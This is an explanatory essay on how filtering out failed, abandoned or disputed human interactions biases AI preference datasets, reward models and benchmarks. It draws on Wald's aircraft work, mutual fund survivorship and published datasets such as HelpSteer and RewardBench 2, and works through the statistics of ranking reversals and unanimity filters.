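# How keeping only successful human interactions biases preference data and benchmarks

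## What is being filtered, and why survivorship bias is the worry

Developers train AI assistants on people's conversations, task demonstrations and ratings of answers, and test them on more data of the same kind. They commonly drop conversations in which the assistant failed at the task, sessions that users abandoned, and answers on which raters disagreed. This makes the data cleaner, but it also changes the mix of people in them, because users who are confused, contradict themselves or change their minds tend to end up in the dropped records.

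Suppose a customer writes to a shop's assistant about returning a lamp. She gives the wrong order number, and the assistant finds no such order. She looks up the right one, then decides she would rather exchange the lamp for a larger model, asks about the difference in price, and closes the window before the answer arrives. The rule described in *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) would exclude this conversation from a training set. The paper's pipeline generates customer-service conversations for training, and it accepts one only if the company's records end in the planned state and the assistant's replies contain the planned information. Language models play the customers in this pipeline, so the filter excludes no real people. But a shop that applied the same rule to its own logs would discard her conversation, and anyone who later read the retained data (the interactions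 left after a filter) would find no sign that customers like her exist.

### Survivorship bias in aircraft and mutual funds

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed a selection and treating them as the whole. The best-known example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on aircraft damage at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for evidence of the popular story that Wald told the generals to put armour where the returning planes had no holes, and found little beyond eight technical memoranda and some later remarks by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Casselman adds that Wald gave no advice on what the military should do. This is nearly right, though Wald did remark on the last page of the memoranda that such results could guide the placing of armour.

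The memoranda are more useful than the legend because they show how to reason about planes that nobody can inspect. CNA, a naval research centre, reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. In one worked example, which uses invented figures, 359 of 400 bombers return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of a plane's surface but have only 19.3% of the hits. The fuselage makes up 34.6% of the surface and has 38.6% of the hits, so someone who only counted holes would reinforce the fuselage.

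Wald instead compared the hits on the survivors with the hits one would expect if every plane had come back. Write $\gamma_i$ for the share of all hits that land on part $i$, $\delta_i$ for that part's share of the hits on returning planes, $q_i$ for the chance that a plane survives a hit there, and $q$ for the chance that it survives a hit anywhere. Then

$$\delta_i = \frac{\gamma_i\, q_i}{q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\gamma_i}\, q .$$

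The value of $q$ comes from the planes that returned with one, two, three or four hits. If a plane survives each hit with probability $q$, then the planes that come back with $j$ hits are a fraction $q^j$ of those that took $j$ hits, and dividing by $q^j$ puts the lost ones back. The restored groups have to add up to the share of planes that took any hit at all, which is 40% here, since 240 of the 400 came home untouched:

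$$\frac{0.170}{q}+\frac{0.072}{q^2}+\frac{0.030}{q^3}+\frac{0.025}{q^4}=0.400 .$$

The solution is about 0.85, so a hit on the engines brings the plane down with probability 0.39, and a hit on the fuselage with probability 0.05.

This works only because Wald took $\gamma_i$ from the surface area of each part. He showed that the returning planes alone could not be used to determine it. Suppose every hole on them is in one half of the aircraft. They would look the same whether the enemy never hit the other half or every hit there was fatal. A dataset of successful conversations has the same gap. If no customer in it misquotes an order number, either customers do not make that mistake or the ones who do never get their refund, and telling these apart takes information from outside the retained data.

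Survivorship bias has been measured in mutual funds. Averaging the past returns of funds on sale today overstates how mutual funds have performed, because it leaves out many of the worst. As Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) point out in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, funds that disappear tend to do so because they performed badly. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, followed 2,071 US equity funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07% in one-year samples and by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years.

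The error grows with the length of the sample because funds seem to close after several poor years rather than one. Under such a rule, a return from the middle of the period affects several successive decisions about whether to close the fund, while a return from the final year affects only one. Survival therefore implies more about returns in the earlier years. Carhart and colleagues prove that the length of the sample would make no difference if funds closed after a single bad year.

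Two further points from the fund data carry over to conversations. People who listed only the funds that still existed were selecting on returns, even if they never looked at them. Leaving out the closed funds also weakened the evidence that good or bad performance persists from one year to the next, so it is unsafe to assume that a filtered dataset errs only towards optimism.

### How assistants learn from people

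*Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. A *trajectory* is the full step-by-step record of one attempt at a task, including the replies of the user or the software. At each step, training makes the model more likely to take the recorded action, whether or not that action was good. This is the reason for *success conditioning*, which means imitating only the actions in successful trajectories.

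Much of what people want from an answer has no definition that a program can check, so developers ask people to compare answers. In the usual setup, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". These records are called *preference data*. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since the person only judged it better than the other one. Some developers have used eight-step scales and then reduced each mark to a win or a loss before training.

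Developers use these wins and losses to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score $r$. A standard method sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$ and adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

A *preference benchmark* is a fixed test that scores a model or a reward model by how well it matches recorded human preferences or users' goals. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an influential test of how well a model meets users' goals. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, following a written instruction that the assistant cannot see. The assistant passes if its replies contain the required facts and the company's database ends up identical to a single goal state. The score from such a test is *measured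 alignment*, which is how well a system does what people want according to the benchmark. This may differ from how well it does so in use.

### Three filters and the users they remove

Three kinds of rule decide which interactions survive:

- A *success filter* keeps an interaction only if it achieved the task.
- A *completion filter* keeps an interaction, or a person, only if the person finished every step.
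- An *agreement filter* keeps a rated item only if the raters agree about it, or keeps a rater only if that rater's answers are consistent.

The success filter removes most confused users, who misstate what they need or do not know it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 users are confused, and that an assistant succeeds with 30% of them and with 90% of the rest. The filter keeps 6 confused users and 72 others, so confused users make up 20% of all users but only about 8% of the data. This is Wald's formula applied to kinds of user instead of parts of an aircraft. The six who remain are also not typical of confused users, because their confusion did the least harm.

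The more often a group's conversations fail, the larger the share of them a success filter removes, but the group need not disappear from the data. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants on emotional customers, draws its training sets from 2,723 successful trajectories, and they still span a variety of emotions.

Benchmark design can also exclude confused users before any conversation takes place. To build τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran a trial and rewrote the instruction to remove ambiguities, repeating this until they were certain that none remained. This keeps the scoring fair. If the instruction does not mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose different ones in different runs, and a fixed goal state would then fail an assistant that did nothing wrong. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in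 the same family, had annotators look for simulated-customer errors that could make even a correct assistant fail, such as invented verification details, contradictory constraints or drift from the assigned goal. They found such errors in 4 of 194 conversations. That is a good result for a simulator with a script to follow, but real customers have no script, and they do misremember details and contradict themselves.

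A success filter can remove conversations in which users change their goals, even when the assistant serves them well. If the check compares the outcome with the customer's original goal, an assistant that follows her from a return to an exchange fails it. Most benchmarks for assistants hold the user's goal fixed, according to Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), whose *AgentChangeBench* contains 315 customer-service tasks in which the goal shifts partway through. On airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92.2% of the shifts without handing the customer to a human, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test with fixed goals could not have measured that gap. However, the shifts follow a sequence written in advance, often with explicit signals, so they may be more orderly than those of real users.

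The completion filter removes people in both of these groups when they leave. Confused customers give up, and customers who have changed their minds no longer need the refund. The filter also removes some satisfied people, because someone who has the answer has little reason to stay for the closing question. This closely resembles the case of the funds, since the filter keeps only those who are still present, and presence is related to how things went. A study that follows people's preferences over several sessions and keeps only those who attended every session does what Carhart and colleagues call look-ahead conditioning, which requires a fund to survive for some minimum time after a reference date.

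The agreement filter removes inconsistent users, who answer the same question differently on different occasions, almost by definition. But inconsistency has several causes. The rater may have been careless. The two responses being compared may have been nearly identical, as in an example Lambert gives from ChatGPT, so that either choice was honest, and a scale with an even number of steps has no way to record a tie. Or the rater may have changed their mind between the two occasions, in which case the filter wrongly treats them as unreliable. When the filter is applied to items instead of raters, it can also delete a question that each rater answers consistently, because different raters want different things.

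### The same filter can help one use and harm another

People use retained data for training assistants, for training models of users or their preferences, and for evaluation. A filter that improves the data for one of these uses can make it worse for another.

The case for filtering is strongest for training an assistant, because the developer wants the model to copy what worked. Prabhakar and colleagues trained models on their filtered conversations, and these beat the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on τ-bench. Leaving out customers whose conversations failed matters more if the assistant needs practice with people like them than if those conversations only show an assistant doing the wrong thing. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who ask for services the assistant cannot provide, wander off the subject, lose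 patience or send half-finished messages. Small models trained only on cooperative customers improved much less with these customers than with cooperative ones.

Success is also an imperfect sign of a good demonstration. *AgentLens* (2026) graded 1,136 runs in which coding agents had produced a correct fix and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which a weak process led to the right result. In conversations, an assistant can also be lucky in how the user behaves. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, reports that with existing simulators, between 48.1% and 60.6% of an assistant's successes came from dialogues in which the simulated user had broken its own instructions, for instance by revealing key information too early or giving in when the assistant struggled. Its own simulator reduced the share to 33.6%. A success filter applied to such dialogues will tend to favour the ones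 in which the user made the task easier.

A model of users needs to represent the people whose conversations were discarded, too. A *user simulator* (a language model that plays the user in training or evaluation) trained only on successful conversations learns that customers know their order numbers and stay to the end. A reward model trained only on pairs that raters agreed on has no data showing that some questions divide people. These errors can spread to the next assistant, because developers use simulators and reward models to train and test it.

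In evaluation, the filter determines which customers the score describes. The assistant in the invented example succeeds with 78% of all customers, but it would score 90% on a test made up only of clear-headed ones. Other measures shift as well. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), which examines how assistants use software tools, warns that measuring efficiency only on successful trajectories may introduce survivorship bias, and it found that failed trajectories were less efficient.

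Some filtering makes a test better. *ARGUS* recommends judging assistants on the dialogues in which the simulated user followed all its instructions, whether the assistant succeeded or failed. This rule selects dialogues by whether the test was sound, so it does not directly favour success. Shim and colleagues likewise reran any simulation in which the customer had not conveyed everything the assistant needed, so that they could fairly attribute a failure to the assistant. The drawback is that their difficult customers, however rude or distracted, always supply the missing facts in the end.

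## What published datasets and benchmarks discard

Papers that introduce a dataset usually have a paragraph on how the builders cleaned it, and most of the documentary evidence on filtering comes from these paragraphs. They nearly always give the filtering rule, less often give the share of records removed, and rarely describe the people whose records were discarded.

### Items on which raters disagree

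*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2025) gives one of the fuller accounts of discarded data. It presents a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote criteria for comparing two answers to a prompt, and three of them then judged the answers by each criterion. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three annotators reached no consensus. Removing this 38% left 3,725 pairs, so the original pool must have held about 6,000.

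Only the 15% results from an agreement filter. The 23% is more like the rewriting of τ-bench's instructions, and it may matter more for confused users, since someone who does not quite know what they want would write a vague criterion. But no outside users took part. The annotators were three computer science PhD students who co-wrote the paper. Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave little room for cultural or personal differences, so the narrow pool should do limited harm. That is plausible, although three people with similar training and a written criterion still failed to agree on 15% of the samples.

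*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can rank long research reports written by AI systems. Three PhD-level annotators ranked the reports independently, agreeing 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The team discarded items on which the annotators still disagreed, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages and there was no clear winner. By that reasoning, none of the annotators was mistaken and a reward model would be right to score two such reports almost equally, but the benchmark has no items that would give it credit for doing so.

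By then, AI judges had already scored the reports, and the team had kept only sets in which the separate scores mostly agreed, the lengths were within 10% of each other and the gap in scores was not too wide. It also removed cases in which the human verdict diverged completely from the AI score, leaving 331 sets.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, which are openly available preference data, show how an agreement filter works in detail. For the version that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe, three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team then did the following:

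1. It kept the three ratings closest to each other.
2. It dropped the task if those three ratings spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of tasks.
3. It averaged the three, rounded to the nearest whole number and excluded the pair from training if the result was zero. This removed 22% of what was left.

About 70% of the tasks, or 7,118 pairs, remained. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the second step and to 0.878 after the third. This rise is weak evidence that the data are reliable, because picking the three closest of five ratings would raise kappa even if people had rated at random. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the rise as a sign of reliability.

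The procedure also removes more disagreement than the 10% and 22% figures measure. Suppose five people give the ratings −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps the three closest, 2, 2 and 3, so the dataset records that the second answer is better. The task counts as retained, but the record doesn't show that two of the five people strongly preferred the first answer. In the third step, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average to −1/3, which rounds to zero, so the procedure turns a two-to-one majority for the first answer into a tie and drops it from the training data.

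Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same rules for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 samples. They also removed every sample for which even one annotator said that neither answer was valid, which presumably takes out many prompts on which both assistants served the user badly. Where the three closest ratings still differed widely, they inferred that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The rule treats these very different problems alike. The paper on the original ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024), acknowledges that the two-point threshold is a compromise between the amount of data and the noise in it, and that some differences come from people's individual preferences.

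Keeping only the pairs that annotators agree on could remove much of a dataset. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. People can also disagree about pairs whose labels have been verified. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, contains 1,331 verified pairs. When people independently rechecked 5% of them, agreement was around 80%.

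People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants rejudged the same pairs of answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were the least stable, so the researchers tested models only on pairs in which a participant had marked one answer "much better". This makes the test cleaner but leaves out cases in which a user's preference is mild or unsettled.

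### Ties and abandoned conversations

Wang and colleagues left zero off the HelpSteer scale to make annotators choose a side and look harder for small differences, so ties arise only from averaging ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes these ties in the public release but does not use them to train reward models.

Although the rule doesn't mention language, leaving out the zeros must remove a larger share of samples from the multilingual part of the dataset than from the general, science and coding parts. Multilingual preferences cluster around zero, while preferences in the other parts cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied annotators for the other parts may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

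Benchmarks, by contrast, look for questions with a right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) started with about 3,000 prompts, most from real conversations, and cut them to 1,865 through manual checks and filtering. It tests correctness because preferences are subjective. In the factuality section, an answer received a label only if two language models independently agreed on whether it was accurate. In the safety section, the team was deliberately conservative wherever users might disagree about what a model should do.

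*RewardBench 2* includes 102 items called Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This is a useful check on arbitrary preferences, but the team wrote the items, so none of them records a case where a real person could not choose. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on guiding AI judges, leaves out the Ties items because they do not fit its evaluation setting, leaving 1,763 cases.

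Jin and colleagues let annotators mark ties. Their own reward model scores 73.68% when the test excludes ties and 65.36% when it includes them. The model is the same, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from how the test handles ties. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Ties there are most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1%, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). Discarding these ties makes such models look easier to tell apart than they are.

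Abandoned conversations are harder to trace because a dataset item usually records the candidate answers but not how the conversation ended. A user who gave up in frustration therefore looks the same as one who left satisfied. *Omni-Reward* has only single-turn items. *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes longer conversations but replaces the assistant's original replies with replies from other models, partly because of the terms for using ChatGPT's output. A complaint such as "no, that's not what I asked" would then follow an answer the user never saw.

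Some open datasets still contain unclear requests. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the prompts in five open datasets. In four, it rated more than 75% of prompts good or excellent, which they attribute to filtering. In the fifth, HelpSteer, it rated 35% average or worse because context was missing or the user's intent was unclear. They then built a new training mixture that keeps only high-quality instructions, which excludes the unclear ones.

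### From agreement with researchers to agreement with a model

OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and tested them before they could start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists the selection criteria, which included how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank several answers. Even after this screening, the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, a figure quoted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

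The researchers were not a very consistent standard either. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, excluding comparisons in which someone was indifferent. Selecting labelers who agree with the researchers therefore favors people who share the researchers' tastes as well as people who work carefully. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) still lists agreement with other annotators and with experts as the two standard criteria for screening.

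Newer datasets rely more on credentials and on filtering the ratings afterwards. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The companies that recruited them required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for coding and fluency for other languages. This pool is much wider than OpenAI's, and annotators didn't have to share the researchers' opinions to be selected. The team still removed annotators who performed poorly, but most of the documented selection now applies to individual items.

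Language models now also do some of the filtering that researchers used to do. To train a reward model, *RightDiff* (2026) took pairs from four existing collections, had a large Qwen model evaluate each pair, and kept only those on which the model's preference matched the original label. One of the four was HelpSteer3, whose pairs had already passed a filter for agreement among people. This rule discards a person's judgment whenever the model disagrees with it. Results from Djuhera and colleagues suggest how often that might happen. In four of their five datasets, a separate reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices. Some of those mismatches must be labeling errors and others the reward model's errors, and a filter like this removes both.

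### People who did not finish

Completion filters can remove most participants. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) studied how repeated conversations with a language model affect people's opinions. It asked Italian adults to discuss climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations and 770 are in the dataset.

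The cleaning had three stages. The first dropped every conversation with fewer than 20 messages, which reduced 5,214 sessions to 4,447. The second dropped people who gave the same answer to all 24 items of a personality and attitude questionnaire. The third dropped anyone who had missed a conversation or left any survey incomplete. The last two stages removed 1,367 complete conversations, leaving 3,080 in the final dataset.

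Carrillo and colleagues give data integrity as their reason, and the check for identical answers is a sensible guard against people who click through without reading. Requiring participants to finish everything is riskier in a study of persuasion, because someone whose opinion had shifted by the second week, or who found the model tiresome, had less reason to return. The study also limited changes of mind through hidden instructions that barred the model from letting the user change the subject. The paper describes the 770 as stratified to represent Italian adults, but the stratification applied to the invitations and does not guarantee that the minority who stayed to the end are representative.

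*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applies a milder filter of this kind, removing 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, failed an attention check or looked abnormal in some other way. The combined count does not separate people who stopped from people who were careless.

### Tasks and demonstrations that failed

Some success filters remove tasks rather than people. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 870 simulated household tasks for models that direct a robot. It includes only tasks that a "teacher" program with full access to the state of the simulation completed in both of the benchmark's modes, one in which the model names objects and one in which it points at them. This ensures that every task is solvable, so failures can be attributed to the model.

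SCOPER's filter depends on whether the teacher succeeds, and the models under test have no influence on it. Some of the remaining tasks are still hard for models, since GPT-6 Astra succeeds on 42.1% of them when it can name objects, while people succeed on 95.4%. But the filter excludes impossible requests, so SCOPER cannot measure how a model would respond to them. A household robot will sometimes get such requests, as the assistants in Shim and colleagues' tests did.

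In imitation learning for robots, the discarded data often come from people, who guide the robot through each task. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) assume that every demonstration succeeded, or "equivalently that any unsuccessful demonstrations are thrown out". Because their method assumes this from the start, they have no count of failures to report.

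Chen and colleagues then apply a second filter, which removes human successes that the robot cannot copy. They train a robot on all the demonstrations, record when it succeeds and fails, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They use the classifier to score each human demonstration and discard those that look too much like the robot's failures. For example, a person may manage to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that copies the grip tends to drop it. They prefer this method to sorting by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and note that even experts have trouble spotting unreliable demonstrations.

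The table compares the rules. Where there is no count of removals, it gives the number kept.

| Dataset or study | Rule for discarding | Share removed | Type of filter | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, *Omni-Reward* | Criterion too vague or too specific; no consensus among raters | 23% and 15% of samples | Clarity check; agreement | Three PhD students |
| Liu and colleagues, *DeepResearch RewardBench* | No consensus after discussion | 331 sets kept after all filters | Agreement | Three PhD-level annotators |
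| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Closest three ratings too far apart; average rounds to zero | 10% of tasks, then 22% of the rest | Agreement | Paid annotators |
| Malik and colleagues, *RewardBench 2* | Failed manual checks or other filters | About 38% of prompts | Mixed, including agreement between AI judges | Users wrote most prompts |
| Carrillo and colleagues, *Talk2AI* | Missed any session or survey; identical answers | 71% of registered users | Completion, plus an attention check | Italian adults |
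| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Incomplete, inattentive or abnormal | 16% of judgments | Completion and attention | Study participants |
| Wei and colleagues, *SCOPER* | Teacher program fails in either mode | 870 tasks kept | Success | None in the filter |
| Chen and colleagues, robot demonstrations | Demonstration failed | No count | Success | Human operators |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 71% loss of registered users also partly reflects ordinary dropout, since most of those lost had left before the researchers applied any rule.

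### Who is missing, and whether it matters

These documents give very little information about who the removed people were. *Talk2AI* comes closest to providing this, because its registration form asked about age, education, employment and trouble paying bills. Comparing those who left with those who stayed would show whether, for example, poorer or less educated people dropped out more. But outsiders cannot make this comparison, because the public files contain records only for the 770 who stayed.

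*Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares different groups of annotators, points out that few preference datasets keep each person's label, and that HelpSteer2 provides combined scores with no annotator identities. Without individual labels linked to annotators, nobody can check whether outlying ratings came from many people who were each careless once or from a few who consistently wanted something else. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) argues that a choice between two answers doesn't show why the annotator made it or how they weighed conflicting principles, so even a complete set of labels would leave out this information.

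A description of a filter also cannot show that scores would change if the discarded data were restored. *Whose Gold?* partially tests this with items that both crowdworkers and experts had judged. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked six models in the same order. Six models are too few to show that the choice of raters hardly matters. *Whose Gold?* estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

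## What conditioning on success does to the data, in mathematics

A filter's effect on a benchmark score or a trained model depends on both the filter's rule and how success and agreement rates vary from one user to the next. Given the rule and those rates, we can calculate the effect with basic probability. The numbers for customers and raters below are invented unless sourced.

### How a success filter can reverse a ranking

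Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, of whom 70% are clear about what they need and 30% are confused. Assistant X succeeds with 90% of the clear customers and 30% of the confused ones. Assistant Y succeeds with 80% and 60%. Y is slightly better overall, with 740 successes to X's 720.

The shop has been running X and now wants a test for comparing assistants. It matches the mix of customers in the test to the mix in X's 720 successful conversations. Of these, 630 come from clear customers and 90 from confused ones, so confused customers make up 12.5% of the test instead of 30%. The table gives each assistant's score on new customers in these proportions, and the scores if the shop had been running Y instead.

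| | All customers (30% confused) | Mix from X's successes (12.5%) | Mix from Y's successes (24.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 72% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Assistant Y | 74% | 77.5% | 75.1% |

X now leads by five points. It also leads, barely, when the mix comes from Y's successes. In this example, the filter favors the assistant that is better with easy customers, whichever assistant produced the data.

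In general, the retained mix follows from Bayes' rule, as in Wald's formula for aircraft. Let $w_g$ be the share of group $g$ among all users, and let $s_g$ be the success rate with that group of the assistant that produced the data. The group's share of the retained data is

$$w'_g=\frac{w_g\,s_g}{\bar s},\qquad \bar s=\sum_h w_h s_h .$$

An assistant with success rates $t_g$ and a true average of $\bar t$ then scores

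$$\sum_g w'_g\,t_g=\bar t+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,t)}{\bar s}.$$

The covariance is positive when the two assistants tend to succeed with the same customers. On the test built from X's successes, this term adds 10.5 points to X's score and 3.5 points to Y's. The term is negative for an assistant that does best with the customers X failed. That assistant would score below its true average, so a success filter does not inflate every score.

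### When the ranking survives

X succeeds 10 percentage points more often than Y with clear customers and 30 points less often with confused ones. These differences cancel when 25% of customers are confused, so X scores higher on any test with a smaller share of confused customers. The true share is 30%, so Y is better overall. Keeping only successful conversations pushes the share below 25%, and so reverses the ranking, whenever the assistant that produced the data succeeds with confused customers less than about 78% as often as with clear ones. This ratio is 33% for X and 75% for Y, so filtered data from either assistant reverses the ranking.

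The filter cannot change which assistant ranks higher by success rate if one is better with every group, because the ranking then doesn't depend on the groups' proportions. But the groups have to be narrow enough. The confused customers who succeed with X are probably the mildly confused ones, and an assistant that is better with confused customers overall could be worse with those. The filter also cannot change the ranking if it removes the same fraction of every group, or if the gap between the assistants is larger than the change it causes.

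Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect rankings to hold up. When researchers rebuilt well-known test sets from scratch, accuracy on the new set was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old one. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) illustrates how this could happen with a model like the one above, in which both test sets contain the same two kinds of image in different proportions. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, prove that it must happen if the better model gets right nearly everything the worse one does and the data do not change too much. Among 66 classifiers tested on the ImageNet photo collection, the worse model in a pair was right and the better one wrong on less than 9% of images, and for most pairs on less than 5%.

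Neither condition is enough without the other. Mania and Sra construct three models that make mistakes independently and score 60%, 70% and 80%. After a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its replacement, they score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first overtakes the second. X and Y do not fully meet the first condition, because each is better with one kind of customer. Real assistants may also differ this way. In tests by Rana and colleagues, two models were more than 40 points apart at acknowledging that a customer's goal had changed.

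The size of the gap between two models also matters when the shift comes from the raters. *Whose Gold?* estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when experts replace crowdworkers. One pair in its data, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping but did not swap.

On some measures, being better in every group of users does not guarantee being better overall. One example is AUROC, a common measure for comparing monitors, which score each conversation by how likely it is to have failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The two conversations may come from different groups, so AUROC also depends on how the monitor scores one group relative to another.

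*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example with three groups. One monitor separates failures from successes perfectly within each group, but gives every conversation in one group a higher score than any in the next. Its AUROC is 100% on a single group, 75% on an equal mix of two groups and 66.7% on an equal mix of all three. A second monitor, whose AUROC is 70.8% on every mix, does worse than the first on each group and on every mix of two groups, but better on the equal mix of three.

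They also found such reversals in real data. They compared 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty, using 11,019 of its answers on four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method won on all four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. Adjusting each method's scores to have the same distribution on every task removed all 66 reversals. In a separate test on four families of distorted images, one method won in every family in 15 comparisons, and in all 15 the winner also won on every mixture. Reversals are therefore possible but not the norm, and some of the mixtures that produce them may never occur in practice.

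### What happens when only unanimous ratings are kept

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A developer asks three raters independently and keeps the item only if they all agree. All three choose A with probability $0.7^3=0.343$, and all three choose B with probability $0.3^3=0.027$. The filter keeps 37% of such items, and A wins 92.7% of those. With five raters it would keep 17%, and A would win 98.6%.

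In general, if each of $k$ independent raters prefers A with probability $p$, the odds of A among the unanimous items are

$$\frac{p^k}{(1-p)^k}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k},\qquad\text{so the log-odds are}\qquad k\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Unanimity among $k$ raters therefore multiplies the log-odds by $k$. In the example with three raters, they rise from 0.85 to 2.54.

Log-odds matter because reward models learn them. The usual reward model is based on the *Bradley-Terry model*. As Lambert explains, this model assigns each answer $i$ a strength $p_i>0$ and assumes that people prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p_i=e^{r_i}$ gives the earlier formula for reward models, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference in reward, $r_A-r_B$. A reward model that fits the unanimous data perfectly will therefore learn reward differences $k$ times too large.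 The fit would not reveal the problem, because rewards multiplied by $k$ still satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

For some purposes this is harmless. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and multiplying every reward by three does not change the order. If a developer generates ten answers and picks the one with the highest reward, the filter does not affect the choice.

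The inflated differences in reward matter when the developer trains an assistant on the rewards. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the standard objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\alpha}$. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and $\alpha=1$. With rewards learned from all the ratings, the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. With rewards learned from unanimous ratings, it gives A 92.7% of the time. Tripling $\alpha$ would undo this only if the filter had tripled every difference in reward. If some items had three raters and others had five, no single value of $\alpha$ would work.

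Whether 92.7% is a mistake depends on what the raters were judging. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) discusses Condorcet's formula for the probability that a jury's majority verdict is correct. If each juror is independently right with probability $p$, and there is no prior reason to favor either side, the odds that the verdict is correct are $(p/(1-p))^m$ to 1, where $m$ is the number of votes for it minus the number against. With $p=0.7$, a unanimous verdict from three jurors is correct with probability 92.7%. So if raters are asked which answer contains a factual error, and each spots it 70% of the time, keeping only unanimous items makes the labels more accurate. But if they are asked which answer they like better, and 70% of people prefer A, there is no fact for them to get right, so the accurate label is 70% and the filter has replaced it with 92.7%.

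Unanimity is a crude standard even for questions of fact. In Condorcet's formula only the margin counts, so a vote of 507 to 493, with a margin of 14, is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. A filter that requires unanimity would discard the stronger evidence. List also shows that the result depends on jurors being equally reliable whichever side is right, which may not be true of raters who, for instance, tend to prefer longer answers.

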